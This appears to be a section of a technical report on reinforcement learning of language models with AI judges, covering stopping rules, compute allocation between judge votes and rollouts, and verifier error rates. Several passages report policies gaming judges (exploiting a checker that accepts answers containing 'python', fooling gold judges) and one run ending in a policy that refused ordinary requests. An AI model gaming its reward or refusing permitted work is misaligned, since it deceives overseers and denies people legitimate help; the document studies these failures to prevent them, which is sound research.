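Stopping at the best point would have gained 3 to 5 percentage points on medical questions and 16 to 22 on science. These gains are slightly overstated, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. The 8-billion-parameter science run peaked near step 200, so stopping there would have saved two thirds of the rollouts and judge calls. But a developer has to train past the peak to see that the score is falling, and waiting for three lower scores in a row, with a check every 20 steps, takes 60 more steps.

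The training judge's own scores do not show when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, they were highest at or just before the final checkpoint, even when quality had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the trainer then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

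gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. In the four runs, the gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the frontier models' scores and always peaked within 100 steps of them. Checking the gap every 25 steps, with 10 answers to each of 300 prompts, adds about 6% to the generation in a run with 2,048 rollouts per step.

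The signal depends on the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. In the runs with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing while judges without the rubric rated the answers as worse overall. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test such signals in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge so they can identify when exploitation starts, and they built an agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

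Some developers stop training very early. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a policy with a judge that compared neighboring answers in groups of 16. It kept the checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, although another checkpoint scored higher with the judge. Some abilities had already declined by step 20.

A stopping rule based on gold scores fails if the policy also deceives the gold judge. In the longest runs by Liu and colleagues, such a rule would have let training continue to the end and kept the policy that refused ordinary requests. The one warning in those runs was that the gold score suddenly began to climb after hundreds of steps of slow progress. A developer could pause training after such a jump and read the answers.

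## Is compute better spent on the judge or on more policy samples?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can grade each rollout more carefully or sample more rollouts. The better choice depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. Each score has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores changes each time it grades the same response, so it averages out over many judgments. Bias, such as extra points for an answer with headings, remains however many judgments are averaged. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, and a judge gives it 6, 8, 7, 9 and 5 in five attempts. If the judge's long-run average for this answer is 7, more attempts will estimate that average more precisely but won't reduce the 2-point bias.

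Only a bias that favors some rollouts in a group over others does harm, because the advantages depend only on the differences between scores.

### How many times to grade each rollout

Suppose the judge grades each rollout k times, and the trainer averages these k votes. Let s² be the variance in true quality among the policy's rollouts for a prompt, and n² the variance of the noise in one vote. Averaging k votes reduces the noise variance to n²/k, so the average score of G rollouts estimates the policy's average quality with variance

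(s² + n²/k) / G

The noise in the policy update follows the same expression, apart from a constant factor, as long as the judge's noise is unrelated to a rollout's gradient. If generating and training on a rollout costs cₚ and each vote costs cⱼ, the total cost is

G × (cₚ + k × cⱼ)

With a budget of C, the developer can afford G = C / (cₚ + k × cⱼ) rollouts. Substituting this into the first expression gives a variance of

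(s² + n²/k) × (cₚ + k × cⱼ) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One is s² × k × cⱼ, which grows with the number of votes, and the other is n² × cₚ / k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes is

k = (n/s) × √(cₚ / cⱼ)

The budget has dropped out. Once a developer has found the best k, any additional compute should go into more rollouts. Since k has to be a whole number, the practical rule is to add another vote to the existing k only if

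k × (k + 1) < (n² × cₚ) / (s² × cⱼ)

Suppose half of the rollouts are worth 1 and half are worth 0, so s² is 0.25. If n² is 0.04 and a vote takes a quarter as much compute as a rollout, the best k is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so one vote is enough. If instead s² and n² are equal and a vote takes a tenth as much compute as a rollout, the best k is √10, or about three. The table shows the variance relative to one vote at the same total compute.

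| Votes per rollout | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2.11 | 0.92 |

Real judges may be closer to the first example. When Weng and colleagues graded the same responses repeatedly, a response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the 18.6% compares two gradings, n² is about a fifth of s². A second vote would then be worthwhile only if it used less than a tenth of the rollout's compute. With their checking programs, the sign changed 11.8% of the time, which lowers the limit to less than 4% of the rollout's compute.

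In the worked example used throughout, a judgment takes 44% as many operations as the policy's own work on a rollout, so one vote is best. If the server reuses the computation from reading the response, a second vote needs only the 16 trillion operations for writing, compared with 168 trillion for everything else. By that count, a second vote is about as useful as more policy samples. But writing is slow, and in ideal processor time the second vote takes nearly 40% as long as everything else, so more samples are the better choice.

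Some developers use many more votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two models debate a solution, and the judge votes eight times on each rollout. A side that wins six of the eight votes gets a reward of 0.75. With equal variances, eight votes are best only if each vote takes between 1/72 and 1/56 as much compute as a rollout. The judge doesn't read the debaters' private reasoning, which reduces the compute it needs. Averaging also turns a yes-or-no verdict into a finer score, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

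A developer can measure both variances by grading a few hundred rollouts twice. The variance n² is half the variance of the difference between each rollout's two scores, and s² is the variance of single scores within a group minus n².

### What a more accurate judge is worth in samples

When a judge only passes or fails an answer, it can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average and a correct one 0.9. The difference between them, which is what the policy learns from, has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. In general it shrinks to

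J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), notes that this scaling is exact when the trainer subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

Random noise in an update falls with the square root of the number of samples. If the signal shrinks to J times its original size, the trainer needs about 1/J² times as many samples for an equally reliable direction. This is 2.8 times as many at J = 0.6 and 1.2 at J = 0.9, so raising J from 0.6 to 0.9 improves reliability as much as collecting about 2.25 times as many samples.

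The gain is smaller if each batch is already large enough that noise matters little. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how quickly a policy improves in that case. The speed is roughly proportional to J if the trainer's other settings stay the same. Raising J from 0.6 to 0.9 would then let the policy reach the same quality in two thirds of the steps, which is equivalent to having 1.5 times as many samples.

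On hard prompts the gain can be larger than 2.25. The noise in the reward depends on the share a of answers that the judge accepts, so the number of samples needed is more exactly proportional to

a(1 − a) / J²

The table applies this to four judges and gives the number of samples needed relative to a perfect judge.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Half of answers correct | A tenth correct |
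|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

When only a tenth of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 40% of the wrong ones rewards almost four wrong answers for every correct one, while a judge that instead rejects 40% of the correct answers rewards only correct ones. The second judge needs less than a quarter as many samples, although J is the same. Experiments by Rad and colleagues on Python programming also suggest that false positives do more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

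By these relations, a better judge is worth using if it raises J² by a larger factor than it raises the total cost per rollout. Whether a reasoning judge meets this condition depends heavily on how the developer counts the cost. The table shows how many more rollouts the developer could run on the same budget with the judge's reasoning turned off. It also shows the J that the judge would need with reasoning to make the reasoning worth keeping, if J is 0.6 without it.

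| Measure of cost | Additional rollouts | J needed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, worked example | 10% | 0.63 |
| Ideal processor time, worked example | about 38% | 0.71 |
| GPU-hours, if the judge used half of them | up to 100% | 0.85 |

The last row corresponds to the runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues. To be a better use of compute than more policy samples, written reasoning needs to improve the judge only slightly if compute is measured in operations, but by a large amount if half of the processors are reserved for the judge.

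### When errors are not independent

The formulas assume that the judge's error rates are the same for all responses and stay constant during training. They also assume that its errors are independent across rollouts and across votes. Independence across rollouts is the most important assumption. It is also the most doubtful, because rollouts in a group answer the same prompt and often resemble one another.

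Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this for rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. If ρ is the correlation, G rollouts provide as much information about the average as

G / (1 + (G − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is 1.70 for a group of eight. With the same correlation, a group of 32 would be worth only 1.84. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.59 for symbolic expressions. Xin didn't separate the effect of prompt difficulty, which can produce such a correlation by itself if the checker makes more errors on hard prompts. Language model judges may also behave differently from rules.

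Correlated errors are less harmful in training than these numbers suggest, because the trainer subtracts the group's average. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks and reversed 10% of the test results. The best validation score averaged 0.900 with correct results, 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at a time, and 0.864 when they reversed individual rollouts. Each figure comes from only two to six runs, but a second model gave the same ordering.

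The reason may be that reversing a whole group flips the sign of the differences between its rollouts but keeps their sizes. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so over many groups it still points in the correct direction when p < 1/2. Reversing single rollouts instead scrambles the ranking within the group.

Plesner and colleagues also show that judges with identical error rates can produce different amounts of noise. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, and errors affect whole groups of rollouts. If the two kinds of error always occur together, 80% of groups have correct advantages and 20% have reversed ones. If they occur independently, 64% are correct, 4% are reversed, and the remaining 32% have no effect because every rollout in the group gets the same reward. The average update is the same either way,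 but the variance of the updates is half as large when the errors are independent.

Reversing up to 20% of whole groups lowered final quality by less than one point, although the confidence intervals include losses of up to 4.3 points. At 20%, J is 0.6, so by the calculation above, training would need 2.8 times as many samples. The policy probably reached nearly the same score because the runs were long enough for it to stop improving. A more accurate judge should therefore help most in short runs, at least when its errors are random.

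Shared errors also limit the benefit of repeated votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as before, with votes in place of rollouts, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

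This changes the best number of votes. If a fraction φ of the noise variance is common to all votes on a rollout, more votes reduce only the remaining 1 − φ. The common part behaves like additional variation between rollouts, so the formula becomes

k = √[(1 − φ)n² / (s² + φn²)] × √(cₚ / cⱼ)

In the second example, a φ of 0.39 reduces the best number of votes from three to two and the gain over a single vote from 21% to about 8%. Repeated votes from one model are probably more correlated than votes from different models. If φ were 0.7, one vote would be best.

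### Why more samples cannot remove a bias

Adding votes or rollouts does not reduce an error that the judge makes on every answer of a certain kind. More rollouts also make the policy more likely to produce such an answer. If one response in a thousand exploits the error, a step with 512 rollouts has a 40% chance of including at least one such response, and a step with 2,048 rollouts has an 87% chance.

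Larger groups also push the policy harder toward rare rewarded responses on each prompt. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65 in a group of 8 and 5.57 in a group of 32. Averaging over the group reduces each rollout's weight, but a larger group is more likely to contain a rare response, and these two effects cancel. The average push toward a rare trick that fools the judge is therefore about 2.1 times as strong with 32 rollouts as with 8. The same is true of a rare correct solution, so large groups are useful on hard prompts if the judge can tell correct solutions from tricks.

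In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, more policy samples did not make up for a poor judge. They replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, but still measured the policy with real tests.

| Judge | Best score | Final score | Step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 | about 209 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 | 179 |
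| Qwen3 4B | 0.704 | 0.652 | 39 |

With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to 0.704 within 39 steps. After that, more rollouts made the policy worse, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. The better judge uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it needs no more arithmetic per token than the smaller one. The results for the two language model judges come from one run each, while those for real tests average four runs.

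Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger cause it to stall or collapse. In one controlled experiment they describe, the policy's accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker and 0.6% with one that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When a similar error occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

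A trusted checker prevented such a collapse only when it supplied the rewards at every second step. Using it at every tenth step made an otherwise permanent stall temporary, but the policy kept producing the trigger.

### What additional judge compute buys

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using more compute on small Qwen3 judges, which picked the better of two responses from RewardBench. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, written reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the compute of a direct verdict. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.16 times the compute of a direct verdict.

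If the errors were random and equally likely in both directions, J would be twice the accuracy minus one, and each gain could be expressed as an equivalent number of additional samples. The last two columns of the table give this number and the total compute per rollout, both relative to a direct verdict. They use the worked example's assumptions of 40 trillion operations for a direct verdict and 128 trillion for the policy's own work.

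| Method | Accuracy | Judge compute | Value in samples | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several votes | 80.0% | 3.00 | 1.06 | 1.48 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.16 | 1.33 | 2.70 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Written reasoning | 89.7% | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.20 |

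By this estimate, reasoning, rubrics and reference answers are all worth more than the rollouts they displace, but voting is not. The figures leave out the compute used to write the reusable rubrics and reference answers. They also overstate the compute needed for worked examples, which are the same for every call, so a server with prefix caching would process them only once. On safety questions, the rubric scored 95.3% and reasoning scored 87.7%.

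The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, is an example of negative J. It chose correctly on 44.5% of the hard chat questions without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing. Rad and colleagues show that a policy trained on such verdicts gets steadily worse, so more samples would only make the decline more consistent.

Measurements from training favor compute-heavy judges less than these benchmark scores do. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in the judge. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts as text. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The text-generating judge used 24.98 hours of judge time and the probe used 2.33, yet the policy trained with the probe scored higher on science questions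 (0.643 versus 0.594). GPT-4o graded the final policies and had also labelled the 500 responses used to train the probe, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular preferences. Both runs used the same number of rollouts, so the time saved by the probe was not spent on more of them.

Larger judges can bring rapidly diminishing returns. *LongR* (2026) trained policies to answer questions about long documents, using a frozen model to measure how informative each step was. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, enlarging the frozen model from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised the overall score from 34.59 to 36.23, but enlarging it further to 32 billion raised the score only to 36.83.

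A small amount of judge compute can be worthwhile when it corrects a known weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, the small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule, improved mathematics results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened training steps by 6%. A similar combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. But a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule on fixed answers improved training by only 0.8 points. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, which should be enough for slow improvement if the errors are random, so the judges' errors probably weren't random.

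A developer could also put the compute into a larger policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a 4-billion-parameter story writer trained with an answer-only judge of the same size averaged a rating of 1,467 across its five best checkpoints. Replacing the judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised this to 1,630, while doubling the size of the policy instead raised it to 1,645. By the operation counts used in this report, both changes increase the compute per story by about 70%. The comparison depends on one gold judge and single runs, and the larger policy also takes more compute to use after training.

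### Comparisons at equal compute

The split between sampling and judging is better studied for models in use than for models in training. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of answering mathematics questions. One was to sample many solutions and take the most common answer. The other was to sample fewer and have a verifier reason about each one several times. With S solutions and V verifications of each, the cost is proportional to

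S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. In the main experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and λ = 2, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Verification was most useful on hard problems. Its quality also mattered, since a trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same performance.

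Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and verifies each one about 2.5 times as often. In the formula for training, by contrast, the best number of votes stays the same as the budget grows. The difference probably arises because the verifier has to pick a single solution. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it might pick by mistake, so it has to be more reliable. A training update instead averages over all the rollouts.

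Their result is a poor guide to training for another reason. Taking the most common answer needs no judge, but it works only when correct solutions reach the same short answer. Essays rarely match word for word, so a developer training a policy to write them can't replace the judge with more samples.

In training without a judge, the best number of rollouts per prompt (the group size) depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 rollouts on 7-billion-parameter models. The models learned the most from a given number of prompts with groups of 32, but for a given amount of compute, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high ones.

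*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly in training. It compares ways of using a fixed budget on mathematics problems whose final answers could be checked exactly, to see whether a more detailed reward justified the extra tokens. The researchers cut each solution at five points, had the policy finish it k times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate. With k = 4, these continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens, so the same budget allowed 50 updates instead of 584.

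The detailed reward was 1.5 points ahead of the simple check after equal numbers of updates, but it fell behind when both had the same budget (the table gives the margin).

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

The allocation formula predicts this order. With four continuations, their randomness contributed only 4% of the update's mean square, so adding more could remove little noise. Each set also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the solution. These figures give a best k of about a quarter, which is less than one continuation. But Singh and colleagues could fall back on an exact reward that took almost no compute, whereas a developer training on essays has to run some kind of scorer. Continuations also measure something different from a judge's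 opinion.

They also found a better use for a small amount of compute: quickly predicting how likely the policy was to solve each prompt, then training mostly on prompts with a success rate near one half. With the same number of tokens, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another. Doubling the learning rate, which takes no extra compute, came within half a point of the same result.

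No published experiment appears to have varied the compute for a reasoning judge and the number of rollouts while keeping total compute fixed. Such a test could compare fewer rollouts scored with written reasoning against more rollouts with answer-only scores, at equal GPU-hours and with a gold judge that plays no part in training. It would take a lot of compute, because the differences may be small and so need many runs to detect. Singh and colleagues used 60 runs per method to establish the gain of 0.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed 7,680 GPU-hours for one run with a reasoning judge, and at that rate even five runs of each kind would take 76,800 GPU-hours.
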